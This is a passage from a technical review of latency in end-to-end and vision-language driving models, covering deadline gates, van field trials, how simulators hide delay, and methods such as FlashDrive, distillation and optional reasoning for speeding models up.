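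Latency figures for the same model can also differ for other reasons. NVIDIA reported 99 ms for Alpamayo-R1 in road tests, while Li and colleagues measured 704 ms for the released version, Alpamayo 1. Differences in software, inputs and settings may explain some of the gap. A developer who plans to use the released version should reproduce the 99 ms figure before relying on it.

Latency figures also differ in which computations they include. *AutoMoT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 117 ms when its VLA recomputes everything and 37 ms when it reuses an earlier interpretation of the scene. The 37 ms covers only producing the new trajectory. The reused interpretation can be much older than that, and in one test it was a second behind the newest image. Even the 117 ms figure doesn't separately list the time for writing out reasoning. AutoVLA takes 1.1 s in its fast mode and 10.5 s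 in its slow mode, according to figures cited in *AutoMoT*, but the GPU used is unknown.

### A latency limit that no benchmark score can override

TRIAGE, the procedure that Huang and colleagues tested on the van, helps a team choose a public driving model for a vehicle whose cameras and computer are already fixed. The team first checks whether the vehicle supplies the camera views each model needs, and then whether the model is fast enough. Next, it runs short tests on local recordings. It ranks the remaining models by benchmark score only after these tests. If the team fine-tunes the chosen model on local data, it must test the result in closed loop before release.

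A model passes the latency check, or gate, if it fits in the GPU's memory and

T_95 ≤ d

T_95 is the 95th percentile of end-to-end latency, measured on the vehicle's own computer under normal operating conditions. The deadline d depends on what the controller does while it waits. If it repeats the last steering and speed command, d is one control tick. If it keeps following the last trajectory and corrects for the car's current position, d can be longer, but the team has to justify the longer deadline with closed-loop tests. The team sets d before measuring any model so that it cannot adjust the deadline to favour one.

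A model is too slow if its computing time alone exceeds the deadline. Even if it does not, the camera and publishing stages may push the total latency over the deadline, so computing time is not enough to accept a model.

A high score does not make up for failing the latency check. In one comparison with a 150 ms deadline, the highest-scoring model missed the deadline. It scored 3.45 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than the best model that met it. More training data does not solve the latency problem either. Fine-tuning changed one model's computing time by 0.18% and made another model 13% slower.

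A 95th-percentile criterion still allows one plan in 20 to be late by any amount, so a model that passes needs a fallback for those plans.

Huang and colleagues tested the effect of missed deadlines in CARLA. For each planning call, they took a latency from earlier measurements of the model. If that latency exceeded the deadline, the simulated car discarded the new command and repeated the last one that had arrived on time. With a deadline of 500 ms, SimLingo collided on 80 to 90% of routes in three towns, compared with 0 to 27% in the same conditions without a deadline.

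Slower models did not necessarily crash more, because a model that sometimes meets its deadline can be more dangerous than one that never does. ORION, a VLA with a median latency of 1.02 s, missed the deadline on all 36,000 calls and never left the start, because the car braked until a first command arrived. SimLingo also stayed at the start when the deadline was 200 ms. At 500 ms, some of its commands evidently arrived in time to set the car moving, and the car then kept repeating them while the scene changed.

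The result depends heavily on the rule of repeating old commands. In another test, the camera images froze for up to 1 or 3 s while the car kept replanning with its current speed and position, and most models' collision rates stayed close to normal. Huang and colleagues conclude that a car tolerates old images better than old commands. But the comparison is uneven because, by their stated settings, each camera was frozen only about 10 to 24% of the time, whereas SimLingo's typical response missed the 500 ms deadline.

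### Field experiments on a full-size van

The van carried an RTX A6000, the same type of GPU as in the laboratory. The van's factory front camera had too narrow a view for any of the models, so the team added wide-angle cameras. None of the camera-based models could plan within the van's 10 ms control tick. The controller therefore followed the latest trajectory, and new plans had a deadline of 1.2 s.

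The first experiment compared computing times on the van and in the laboratory. With no other program running, three of the five models tested were more than 10% slower on the van, even though the type of GPU, weights and inputs were the same. With the van's standard programs running, Alpamayo 1.5 took 4.53 s, compared with 0.96 s in the laboratory. Closing the display tools and an unneeded camera process reduced this to 2.01 s, which was still too slow.

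The team then measured end-to-end latency with the van parked and had five of the models drive it on a 143 m route with a straight section and a right turn. The speed limit for the test was 4 m/s (14 km/h). A trip ended when the safety driver took over. The benchmark score in the table combines safety, progress and comfort on recorded driving.

| Model | Benchmark score | Computing time on the van, median | End-to-end latency, 95th percentile | Plans over 1.2 s | Trips completed |
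|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVA | 91.2 | 1.03 s | 1.580 s | 291 of 291 | 0 of 5 |
| ReCogDrive | 90.4 | 0.74 s | 1.204 s | 38 of 562 | 0 of 5 |
| DriveVLA-W0 | 90.3 | 0.56 s | 1.007 s | 7 of 310 | 4 of 5 |
| LTF | 84.1 | 0.05 s | 0.772 s | 1 of 5,617 | 5 of 5 |
| Latent-WAM | None | 0.11 s | 0.884 s | 0 of 2,870 | 5 of 5 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | None | 1.62 s | 2.102 s | 326 of 326 | Not driven |

DriveVA and ReCogDrive had the highest scores and met the deadline when only computing time was counted. Both missed it on end-to-end latency, and neither completed a trip. The safety driver took over from DriveVA after 20 to 124 m and from ReCogDrive after 42 to 82 m. DriveVLA-W0, the highest-scoring model that met the deadline end to end, left its lane in the turn on one trip and completed the other four.

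The latency check therefore predicted which models would complete the route, but latency may not have caused all the failures. ReCogDrive missed the deadline by 4 ms, which Huang and colleagues consider too little to explain five failed trips. In a separate experiment, DriveVA drove a longer loop at up to 5.4 km/h. The safety driver took over three times in 6.1 minutes when the controller followed trajectories, and four times in 7.4 minutes when it held each command until the next plan. A rater who did not know which controller was active attributed four of the seven takeovers to bad plans, two to outside causes and one to an old command.

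A test with LTF isolates the effect of delay better because the model stayed the same. The team held back each finished plan for an extra 0.5, 1 or 2 s. Even the two shorter delays made plans miss the 1.2 s deadline, but LTF completed all three trips at each, with jerky steering at 1 s. At 2 s, the steering wheel swung further and further from side to side, and the van left its lane on both trips. The deadline was therefore cautious for this route and speed.

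It would not be cautious in ordinary town traffic. At 4 m/s (14.4 km/h), a car that brakes at 8 m/s² can wait 4.75 s before it has to brake for a pedestrian 20 m ahead, but at 50 km/h it can wait only 0.57 s. The trials also covered few trips, used one vehicle on a short route, and did not test emergency stops.

Meeting the deadline was not enough to keep the van in its lane, even at low speed. After fine-tuning on local recordings, LTF planned paths closer to a human driver's, and the average error fell from 1.12 m to between 0.84 and 0.88 m. Its plans were about as recent as before, but the van drifted out of its lane on both trips, and the team rejected the fine-tuned version.

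## What delay does to driving

The two models on the van with the highest benchmark scores completed no trips. Most benchmark scores come from tests that don't penalize slow answers. A test can show how delay affects driving only if the driving scene keeps changing while the model computes.

### Why most scores leave out delay

Open-loop scores do not account for latency, so they can favour a slower setting. *DriveWLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that combines a VLM with a network that predicts how the scene will develop. The model refines its trajectory in small steps. On NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded driving with scores from 0 to 100, it scored 90.6 with five steps at a latency of 810 ms, and 90.8 with ten steps at 970 ms. A car at 50 km/h travels another 2.2 m in the extra 160 ms.

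Most closed-loop scores leave out delay because the simulator waits for the model. Bench2Drive runs in synchronous mode because it uses the software of the CARLA Leaderboard, an older benchmark. In this mode, the simulated world stops until the model returns a command, then advances by a fixed step, usually 0.05 s. *Software-Hardware Co-Optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that Bench2Drive therefore cannot show the effect of latency.

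A very slow model can score almost as well as a fast one on Bench2Drive. *SWIFT* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a driving score of 80.3 for its planner, also called SWIFT, which takes 0.11 s per decision. It lists UniDrive-WM at 79.3, with 2.5 s per decision. At 50 km/h, a car would travel 1.5 m while SWIFT made a decision and 35 m while UniDrive-WM did.

Calling the model less often saves computation but does not reintroduce the delay before its answers arrive. The public LMDrive agent, for example, runs its model on every other tick and repeats the previous command in between, according to *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026).

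A simulator that runs slower than real time can also make a model look faster than it is. In *Patronus* (2026), CARLA shares one consumer GPU with Alpamayo 1.5 and advances only as fast as the control loop allows. The model's median computing time is about 5 s of simulated time, close to the 6.4 s that each plan covers. A tester comparing latency with a time budget has to measure both in simulated seconds.

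### How to include the delay

The simplest method is to inject a fixed delay, holding back each command for, say, 500 ms while the simulated world keeps moving. The result does not depend on the test computer, and repeating the test with different delays shows the delay at which driving breaks down. The simulator in *Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (2026) is built only for this kind of test. It simulates a robot following a recorded path at up to 2 m/s, without images or a physics engine, so hundreds of runs take minutes. It can compare ways of using late answers, but it cannot show what a model misses in an old image.

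In asynchronous simulation, the simulated world keeps moving while the model computes its answer. The results include the effect of occasional very slow answers, but they apply only to the computer used and its load at the time. Tests in a real car, such as the parking-lot trials of Ramabadran and colleagues, work the same way.

Ji and colleagues wanted realistic latencies without CARLA's own asynchronous mode, which has no common clock and can lose data or crash. Their "real-time synchronous" method times each model call and then advances the simulation by a matching number of steps, while the car repeats its previous steering, throttle and brake values. The number of skipped updates is

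n = max(0, int(t/Δt) − 1)

Here t is the measured latency, Δt is the simulation step, and int drops the decimals. With a latency of 0.13 s and steps of 0.05 s, n is 1, and the car keeps its old command for two steps, or 0.10 s. The rounding favours the model because it ignores 0.03 s of delay in this example, and a latency just under 0.10 s causes no skipped updates.

### Holding a command or following a plan

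While the model computes, the car either holds its last command or keeps following its last trajectory, correcting for its current position at every time step. The results of a delay test mean little unless the tester states which of these the car did.

Suppose a car is leaving a bend and the command to straighten the wheel arrives late. If the car holds its steering angle for a time t, it ends up to the side of its intended path by roughly

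e ≈ ½ × (v·t)²/R

where v is the speed and R is the radius of the bend. At 50 km/h and a radius of 100 m, the car is 1 m off its path after 1 s and 3.9 m off after 2 s. In a lane 3.5 m wide, a car 1.9 m wide has only 0.8 m to spare on each side. A car that follows a trajectory does much better, because the trajectory already includes the end of the bend and the controller straightens the wheel there without a new answer from the model.

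TRIAGE (Huang et al.) makes the same argument in general terms. Holding a command ignores everything the car's motion sensors measure during the delay, so errors accumulate. Following a plan limits the loss to a constant times the plan's "drift", which is how far the old plan differs from the one the model would make now. This limit holds only if the controller steadily reduces deviations from the plan.

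Drift is small when the scene develops as the model expected. But if a pedestrian steps out, the old plan may lead straight towards them, and following it precisely does not help. Following a plan can keep the car in its lane during a delay, but it does not give the car more time for an emergency stop. The plan also has to expire at some point. In *ROSE-Drive* (2026), the car skips the model call on about 71% of simulation steps and keeps driving between calls only while it has a plan or other output that is still valid.

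The controller also needs fresh position data. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) describes lane keeping in the CARLA simulator with a controller that got the car's position only from delayed camera images. Lane keeping became unstable first where the routes needed the most steering.

There are few direct comparisons of the two rules. When DriveVA drove the van, takeovers were about as frequent under either rule. However, the formula predicts little difference at the trial's speed of 5.4 km/h except in tight turns, so the trial provides almost no evidence about town traffic.

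### Collapse at half a second to a second

The SWIFT team tested its planner on all 220 Bench2Drive routes, with three random seeds per delay. Each decision used the images available when the computation began, and the command took effect after the injected delay. Until then, the car held its previous throttle, brake and steering values.

| Added delay | Driving score | Success rate | Successful runs out of 660 |
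|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 80.3 | 56.4% | 372 |
| 100 ms | 75.6 | 52.1% | 344 |
| 500 ms | 50.2 | 16.7% | 110 |
| 1,000 ms | 11.3 | 0.9% | 6 |

Scores at the same delay varied by no more than about 3 points between seeds, far less than they fell when the delay rose from 100 to 500 ms. SWIFT's own latency is 110 ms, so the score of 75.6 is a better measure of the planner's performance than the headline score of 80.3.

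Wang and colleagues conclude that closed-loop driving requires a latency of about 100 ms. The test supports this for SWIFT when each command is held until the next one takes effect, but it changed the decision rate along with the delay. The next decision began only when the previous command took effect, so a delay of 1,000 ms also meant one decision per second. At that delay, the images behind each command were one second old when the car started to use it and two seconds old when the next command replaced it. A planner that delivers a new trajectory every 100 ms, each based on images one second old, might do considerably better.

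### A cliff near 150 milliseconds

Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, found a sharp drop at a much shorter delay. They tested a small image-recognition network, with no language model, on four CARLA routes at three traffic densities, giving 12 runs for each combination of delay, network version and image resolution. The car kept following its last command until a new one arrived, and at delays of 100 ms or more, the delay also set the time between decisions.

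With delays of up to 100 ms, the car completed 92 to 100% of runs and collided in 0 to 25%. At 200 ms, it completed at most 8% and collided in 83 to 100%. Driving began to worsen at about 150 ms, with collisions increasing before route completion fell. At full image resolution and 150 ms, one version still finished 11 of 12 runs but collided in 7 of them. It crossed lane markings 67 times per route on average, compared with 10 at 100 ms.

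Each setting had only 12 runs, so one run changes a rate by about 8 percentage points. The increase in collisions between delays of 100 and 200 ms is too large to be chance, but the exact delay at which the sharp rise occurs is uncertain.

### A gentler slope, and the cost of slow frames

Ji and colleagues applied fixed latencies to UniAD, a planner with no language model, which GPT-Driver's developers had used for comparison. On Bench2Drive, UniAD's driving score was 40.6 at 24 decisions per second, 37.6 at 10 and 32.9 at 1. It lost only about a fifth of its score at the slowest rate, whereas SWIFT lost six-sevenths.

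UniAD failed on many routes at any speed, so delay had less room to lower its score. The tests may also differ in what they delay. The description of the real-time synchronous method does not make clear whether the command after a skip uses an image from before or after the skipped steps. If it uses a new image, the car decides less often but does not act on old information. Differences of a point or two mean little in this test, because UniAD scored higher at 3 decisions per second (35.6) than at 5 (33.7).

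The researchers then used each model's measured latency to determine which updates it skipped. UniAD averaged 2.3 decisions per second and scored 30.7, compared with 33.5 at a fixed 2 per second. Its average rate was higher than the fixed one, but a few frames took far longer than the rest.

Many of those slow frames came from a part of UniAD meant to prevent collisions. When the model predicts that something may block the planned path, it runs an extra optimisation that takes more than 150 ms. The car therefore responded most slowly when an obstacle was ahead. Removing the module that triggers this step raised the driving score by 17%. A language model that reasons longer about a dangerous scene could cause the same problem, and a test with a constant delay would not reveal it.

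### A lower score with better safety measures

DriveWLA's developers ran their model twice on the same 436 scenarios in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs realistic scenes from recordings of real streets. In the first set of runs, the simulation paused while the model computed each trajectory. In the second, the simulation kept running, and the car received each trajectory when the computation finished, after 1.73 s on average. That figure includes rendering and image processing on an A100 data-centre GPU.

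| Measure (0 to 100, higher is better) | Simulator waits | Simulator keeps moving |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 41.5 | 29.4 |
| Route completion | 55.0 | 42.7 |
| No at-fault collision | 65.8 | 73.3 |
| Time to collision | 59.3 | 63.5 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 95.1 | 93.3 |
| Comfort | 75.8 | 41.2 |

The overall score fell although both collision measures improved. The way HUGSIM calculates the score explains how this can happen. At every simulation step, it computes

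s = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C)/7

NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for time to collision and C for comfort. A scenario's score is the average of s over the run, multiplied by the share of the route completed. Comfort has a smaller weight than time to collision, but with delay it fell by 35 points, which lowered s more than the 4-point gain in time to collision raised it. The average of s fell by 8% and route completion by 22%. Together these account for nearly all of the 29% drop in the overall score.

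Wang and colleagues do not explain why the collision measures improved. The most likely reason is that the car travelled less far and so met fewer hazards. The measures average over the time driven, so they can improve when a car makes little progress. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that delay made the car safer, and collisions per kilometre would be more informative.

Delay did the most harm in difficult scenarios. The score fell by 19% in easy scenarios and 23% in medium ones, but by about half in hard and extreme ones.

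Delay could also change which model looks best. When the simulator waits for each model to decide, DriveWLA scores 41.5 and the planner DrivoR scores 32.5. DriveWLA's score with delay is below DrivoR's score without it, so a fast version of DrivoR might win if both were tested with delay. The comparison gives no result for DrivoR with delay, so these figures can't confirm this.

A faster setting is not always better. Cutting DriveWLA's refinement steps from ten to five reduced its latency from 1.73 s to 1.61 s, but also lowered its asynchronous score from 29.4 to 26.3. The model was already so late that better plans helped more than saving another 0.12 s. Weng and Yun found a similar trade-off at much shorter delays. Their car ran 42 red lights in 12 runs with smaller images and a 50 ms delay, compared with 14 at full resolution and 100 ms, probably because distant traffic lights were too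 small to recognise in the smaller images.

### How far the thresholds carry over

None of these experiments gives a maximum latency that applies to every car, first because the effect of a delay depends on speed. The distance travelled during a delay grows in proportion to speed, and the sideways error from holding the steering fixed grows with the square of speed. On the 100 m bend, a one-second delay puts a car 1 m off its path at 50 km/h and 8 cm off at the van's 4 m/s.

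Delay may do more harm to planners that drive faster. VAD, another planner without a language model, averaged about 105 ms per decision in the real-time synchronous test and scored 25% below its published result. It drove at 166% of the speed of nearby traffic, and Ji and colleagues think this made it more sensitive to delay. The planner TCP drove at 60% of the speed of nearby traffic and its score barely fell, although it also computed its decisions twice as fast as VAD.

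Results from small vehicles can look reassuring for the same reason. *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (Couto, Antonelo and Zipperer, 2026) reports a simulation of its miniature car with camera images delayed by up to 300 ms. The car stayed on all four routes, though its average error on the most sensitive one grew from 2.5 cm to 11–12 cm. At 0.15 m/s, the car moves 4.5 cm in 300 ms, or about a fifth of its wheelbase (the distance between its axles). A full-size car with a wheelbase of 2.8 m would cover the same fraction in that time at about 6 km/h.

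The delay a car can tolerate also depends on its controller. The thresholds from SWIFT and from Weng and Yun apply to cars that hold their last command. The van, which followed LTF's plans at low speed, tolerated an extra second of delay. A developer whose car follows trajectories can therefore expect lane keeping to break down at longer delays, but has no reason to expect the same of emergency braking.

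Training with delays may help as well. SWIFT used the same weights at every injected delay, so it had no chance to adapt to them. In *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz*, planned positions were on average 3.1 cm from the reference after training with random delays, compared with 3.7 cm after training without delay. Both figures come from tests with no delay, so they show only that this training did not reduce normal accuracy. As Huang and colleagues explain, a model can learn to predict regular motion during a delay, such as the progress of its own car or of a steadily moving truck. It still cannot react to something that appeared after the image was taken.

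### What to demand of a reported score

A reader who wants to know how a model would drive on a road should look for the following details.

- **What the world did during the computation.** If it waited, the score describes a model with an infinitely fast computer.
- **What the car did in the meantime.** The report should state whether it held a command or followed a plan, how fresh its position data were, and what it did when the plan ran out.
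- **The delay itself.** This means end-to-end latency on the intended hardware, including the slowest answers. The test should replay measured latencies in the order they occurred, since UniAD's slow frames came when obstacles were ahead.
- **Scores at several delays.** Useful points are zero, the model's typical latency, its 95th percentile and something longer, so that the reader can see how close the system is to a cliff.
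- **Speeds, and collisions per kilometre.** Route completion alone can hide collisions, and a low collision rate can hide a car that hardly moves.
- **The number of runs.** Even if a car has no collisions in 12 runs, its true collision rate could be as high as 22% per run, at 95% confidence.

*SlackDrive* (2026) reports a planning score for each of three latency limits. Its system scores 83.3 at 180 ms, 85.9 at 250 ms and 87.8 at 340 ms, and some competing methods have no valid result at 180 ms. An engineer can see from these scores how much a tighter deadline lowers plan quality. Finding out whether the car crashes would still require a closed-loop test with the same limits.

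## Shortening the model's answer time

A team whose driving model misses its deadline can speed up the stages of the calculation or have the model reason less. Either change can alter how the car drives, so the team has to test it in closed loop. Most published closed-loop tests use simulators that pause until the model answers. These tests can show whether a change has made the driving worse, but their scores don't reflect any benefit from faster answers.

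Several of the results below come from AlpaSim, Nvidia's open-source simulator, which rebuilds street scenes from recordings. Nvidia says that the driving model and the renderer take turns within a scene, and that artificial latency is optional. Unless a tester adds it, the simulation pauses while the model computes.

### FlashDrive, stage by stage

In August 2026, Li and colleagues published FlashDrive, a set of five changes that cut the computing time of Alpamayo 1.5 from 717 to 151 ms on an RTX PRO 6000.

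| Change | Stages it shortens | Time saved | Share of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer pauses between GPU operations | Encoding, reasoning, trajectory | 204 ms | 36% |
| Reusing work on earlier frames | Encoding, prefill | 158 ms | 28% |
| Drafting several tokens at once | Reasoning | 112 ms | 20% |
| Fewer denoising steps | Trajectory | 63 ms | 11% |
| Lower numerical precision | Mostly prefill and reasoning | 25 ms | 4% |

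Li and colleagues measured the savings from the middle three changes separately, adding each one to the first change. Together, the three changes saved 337 ms, slightly more than the sum of their separate savings.

Each answer takes hundreds of small GPU operations, and the GPU often idles while the main processor issues the next one. FlashDrive reduces these pauses by recording the whole sequence once, replaying it with a single instruction, and merging some of the small operations. The model's calculation stays the same, so this is the least risky change and a sensible first step.

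**Reusing frames.** Alpamayo 1.5 takes four frames from each of four cameras. The window moves forward by one frame at each step, so three quarters of the images were already in the previous input. FlashDrive encodes only the newest frame from each camera. For the other frames, it keeps the language model's key-value cache, which stores intermediate results used to process later tokens. The combined time for encoding and prefill fell from 229 to 72 ms.

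The cached results are only approximately right, because the model computed them when the older frames had different neighbours. Without retraining, the average distance between a planned position and the human driver's position rose from 1.72 to 2.04 m. Retraining the trajectory decoder reduced it to 1.73 m, whereas retraining the language model raised it to 4.69 m. A team that adopts this method therefore has to retrain the right part of the model and check the result.

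In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the full model checks them in one pass. The check takes little longer than generating a single token, because the GPU reads the full model's weights once in either case. FlashDrive drafts eight tokens at a time, and the full model accepts 5.6 on average, so a typical 16-token explanation needs about three passes instead of 16. This cut the reasoning time from 171 to 58 ms. Drafting 16 tokens at a time raised the number accepted to about eight but saved no further time, because drafting and checking also took longer.

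Drafting works well for driving explanations because they are short and follow a template. In an unusual scene the wording may be harder to predict, so the full model would reject more of the draft and the answer would take longer. Engineers should measure latency on such scenes separately.

**Fewer denoising steps.** The trajectory decoder turns random numbers into a trajectory in eight steps, each of which normally needs a full pass through the decoder's network to compute a correction. The correction changes a lot between steps at the beginning and end, but hardly at all in the middle. FlashDrive reuses an earlier correction for four of the eight steps, which cut this stage from 114 to 48 ms.

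With this change alone, the error of a single plan fell from 1.67 to 1.54 m, but the error of the best of six plans rose from 0.77 to 0.81 m, probably because the six plans became more alike. Less variety would matter in a car where a later component chooses among the plans.

**Lower precision.** FlashDrive stores the language model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16 and computes with 8-bit intermediate values. The trajectory decoder stays at 16 bits because it is more sensitive to rounding. According to the bandwidth formula given earlier, quartering the size of the weights should also quarter the time per token, but reasoning time fell only from 58 to 45 ms. Drafting had already reduced how often the GPU reads the weights, which probably left less time to save. Memory use fell more, from 31.6 GB to 18.3 GB when producing six trajectories, so the model fits on a 24 GB graphics card.

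The 151 ms leaves out the camera and publishing stages. In the earlier example of a pedestrian 20 m ahead, the end-to-end latency could be at most 140 ms with slow brakes, so the accelerated model would still be too slow. On the compact Jetson Thor computer, FlashDrive cut the computing time from 3.8 to 0.94 s. In the earlier overtaking example, that could be fast enough to start the overtake (a budget of 2.1 s), but it is too slow to abort one (a budget of 0.9 s).

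### What 100 simulated clips can show

Li and colleagues also tested both versions of the model on 100 randomly chosen clips in AlpaSim. The simulator evidently paused until the model answered, because the time they report for each simulation step (1,150 ms before and 463 ms after) includes rendering. The intervals in the table assume that each rate is a share of clips and that the two sets of runs are independent.

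| Event | Original | FlashDrive | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 19% | 15% | −4 (−14 to +6) |
| Leaving the road | 41% | 32% | −9 (−22 to +4) |
| Wrong lane | 45% | 51% | +6 (−8 to +20) |

Every interval includes zero, so the test does not establish that FlashDrive drives more safely or that it picks the wrong lane more often. A large loss of safety is unlikely, though, because a rise in collisions of more than about six percentage points would fit the data poorly. Confirming a fall from 19% to 15% would take roughly 1,400 clips per version. Fewer might be enough if the analysis compared the two versions clip by clip, because both drove the same scenes.

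AlpaSim's standard scenes last 20 seconds, so 100 of them amount to 33 minutes of driving. With a collision in 15% of clips, the accelerated model had one about every two minutes. Rates like these can help compare two versions of a model, but they are no use for estimating how often either would crash on a road. Since the simulator waited for the model's answers, any real improvement must have come from changes to the model, such as the retrained decoder, and not from quicker reactions.

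A developer who publishes as michaelvu1207 got a less favorable result in a smaller test, reported in *SIMFORGE-D1.5*. The test ran Alpamayo 1.5 with and without FlashDrive once on each of 32 AlpaSim scenes. The car left the road in nine scenes with FlashDrive and in five without it, and caused a collision in three scenes either way. The test took half as long with FlashDrive, which suggests that this simulator also waited for the model's answers. A difference of four scenes could easily be chance, but a team that speeds up a model still should not assume from a paper's result that the driving is unchanged.

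### Smaller models

Distilling a model into a smaller one shortens every stage that depends on model size. To make SIMFORGE-D1.5, michaelvu1207 removed the parts of Alpamayo 1.5 that least affected its behaviour, trained the remainder to imitate the original, and repeated these two steps. The resulting model is 35% smaller and passed 24 of the 32 scenes, as many as the original, but its average score was slightly lower (0.66 against 0.71).

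NVIDIA intends its large Alpamayo models to serve as teachers for smaller models, not to drive cars directly. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, they run in the cloud, and developers can distill them into smaller models for the in-car computer DRIVE AGX Thor. NVIDIA says the largest, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters. At 2 bytes per parameter and the 1,000 GB/s assumed earlier, it would need 68 ms per token, so even a 15-token explanation would take about a second.

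### Reasoning only when needed

In November 2026, Nvidia released Alpamayo 2 Edge, a model with 2 billion parameters for use in the car. According to Nvidia's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), the model writes out its reasoning only when a scene calls for it and otherwise goes straight to the trajectory. With speculative decoding and other optimisations, it takes 160 to 190 ms from camera image to trajectory on DRIVE AGX Thor. This figure comes from the page's summary, which Nvidia labels as AI-generated, so a developer should measure it again. It is a computing time on the target hardware, and no simulator was involved.

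A model that skips reasoning in routine traffic has a lower average latency, but the time budget still has to cover the calls that include reasoning. Those calls are likely to come in difficult scenes, much as UniAD's slow collision checks came when an obstacle was ahead. An engineer therefore needs separate latency distributions for calls with and without reasoning, and also has to know how often the model fails to reason when it should.

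FactorDrive, by Huang and colleagues, varies the depth of reasoning instead of switching it on or off. The model first writes a short plan naming the factors that matter in the scene, such as the lane geometry, a traffic light or a merging car. It then selects from four kinds of reasoning: spatial relations, interactions with other road users, alternative actions, and the car's own motion. It might need only one on an empty road but all four at a busy junction. The model learned this from about 117,000 examples written by another language model, with a third model as judge.

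A further stage of training rewards FactorDrive for correctly formatted answers and good trajectories. The reward has no term for time, so it does not penalize a longer chain of reasoning, even one that improves the trajectory only slightly. Huang and colleagues tested FactorDrive on nuScenes and NAVSIM, which use recorded driving instead of a simulation that keeps moving while the model reasons, so latency did not affect the scores. A developer who wants to use this method in a car could add a length penalty to the reward or cap the number of tokens.

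### Reasoning that can be switched off

A car that must decide by a fixed deadline needs to drive well even when there is no time to reason. *DRIFT* (Aghajanzadeh, Wong and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that can run with or without its language model. When the language model is on, it writes a comment on what the car should do and why, and the planner receives 16 vectors that summarise the model's internal state. When it is off, a small network estimates similar vectors directly from the driving features. The planner trains only on the estimated vectors, so it does not learn to depend on the language model.

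The language model has just 135 million parameters. On a Jetson AGX Orin, an onboard computer older than Thor, each decision took 35 ms without the language model and 172 ms with it. The team tested the system on Bench2Drive, where the simulator waits for the model.

| Use of the language model | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Never | 95.97 |
| Every second frame | 97.03 |
| Every frame | 96.06 |

If the written reasoning helped at each decision, using it on every frame should help at least as much as using it on every second frame. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues suggest that the language model and the small network complement each other, with the former capturing the wider scene and the latter nearby cues. Chance could also explain the result. The 95% interval for the best gain, 0.2 to 2.0 points, excludes zero, but the team calls the gain "indicative" because they tried several rates and picked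 the best on the same benchmark.

The gain was concentrated in scenes where the car has to negotiate with other road users. On 15 routes with a left turn across oncoming traffic, the score rose from 84.5 to 96.9. Reasoning could plausibly help with such turns, but two routes going from complete failure to success would be enough to produce the increase. The extra 137 ms of delay could also matter during these turns, and the simulator did not count it. In AlpaSim, which also pauses by default while the model computes, DRIFT scored 89.5 with and without the language model.

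Training on language may have helped even when the language model was off. After two rounds of training on questions about driving scenes, the score with the language model off rose from 95.45 to 95.94, and collisions with pedestrians fell from seven to two. The collision counts are small, but a benefit of this kind would not add to the car's response time.

### Training with reasoning, driving without it

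In *TacitVLA*, Lu, You and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility. They trained three versions of a 3.9-billion-parameter driving model on the same 3.8 million driving events. The first never learned to write reasoning. The second learned to write it and, when driving, does so before planning a trajectory. The third, TacitVLA, learned from the same reasoning text, but its trajectory decoder could not access the reasoning tokens, so the model can skip writing the text when driving.

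The argument for doing so is that the written reasoning adds no new information about the road, because the model derives it from the same images and vehicle data that the trajectory decoder uses. Writing the reasoning out does give the model more computation, and learning to write it may improve how the model represents the scene. Comparing the three versions separates these two effects.

Each version drove 441 AlpaSim scenes three times. The table gives averages, with latency measured on an H100 data-centre GPU.

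| | No reasoning | Writes reasoning | TacitVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | 127 ms | 269 ms | 127 ms |
| Overall scene score | 46.4% | 52.3% | 52.5% |
| Scenes passed | 50.1% | 56.4% | 55.8% |
| Scenes with an at-fault collision | 6.9% | 5.5% | 6.7% |
| Scenes in which the car left the road | 9.5% | 9.0% | 10.0% |
| Distance per infraction | 0.87 km | 1.01 km | 0.87 km |

Learning to reason raised the scene score by about six points, and writing out the reasoning at run time didn't raise it further. Lu and colleagues conclude that the text isn't needed when the car drives. The overall score supports this, but the safety measures support it less clearly. TacitVLA had about as many infractions per kilometre as the version without reasoning. The version that writes its reasoning drove 0.14 km further per infraction than TacitVLA, and the share of scenes in which it caused collisions was 1.2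 percentage points lower. Both gaps are larger than the typical variation between runs (at most 0.08 km and 0.5 points for these two versions). Waiting for the text may therefore make the driving somewhat safer, although three runs per scene are too few to be sure.

By default, AlpaSim waits for the model to answer. The scores were nearly equal, so there is no evidence that the extra 142 ms affected them. A car at 50 km/h travels about 2 m in that time. TacitVLA would probably have gained an advantage if the simulation had kept running while the models computed their answers.

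Leaving out the text also removes the explanation that an engineer could read after an incident. TacitVLA can still write one while the car carries out the trajectory, but the trajectory does not depend on that text, so the explanation would show how the model describes the scene, not why the car moved as it did. In DRIFT's tests, stated and planned speed changes agreed more often when the planner used the reasoning (93% of the time) than when it did not (87%).

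### Fitting the calculation to the deadline

To allow for other programs that slow down the car's computer, *SlackDrive* adjusts the size of the calculation before each call. It first measures the normal latency and plan quality of several settings, which differ in how many image tokens the model processes. While the car drives, it compares recent latencies with the normal ones and predicts the latency of each setting b as

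L(b) = L₀(b) × (μ + κσ)

L₀(b) is the setting's normal latency, μ is a running average of the ratio of recent latency to normal latency, σ is the typical error in predicting that ratio, and κ is a safety factor. Suppose a setting normally takes 100 ms, recent calls took 1.3 times as long as normal, σ is 0.1 and κ is 2. The predicted latency is 100 × (1.3 + 2 × 0.1) = 150 ms, so the setting is allowed under a limit of 180 ms. The system picks the allowed setting with the best plans.

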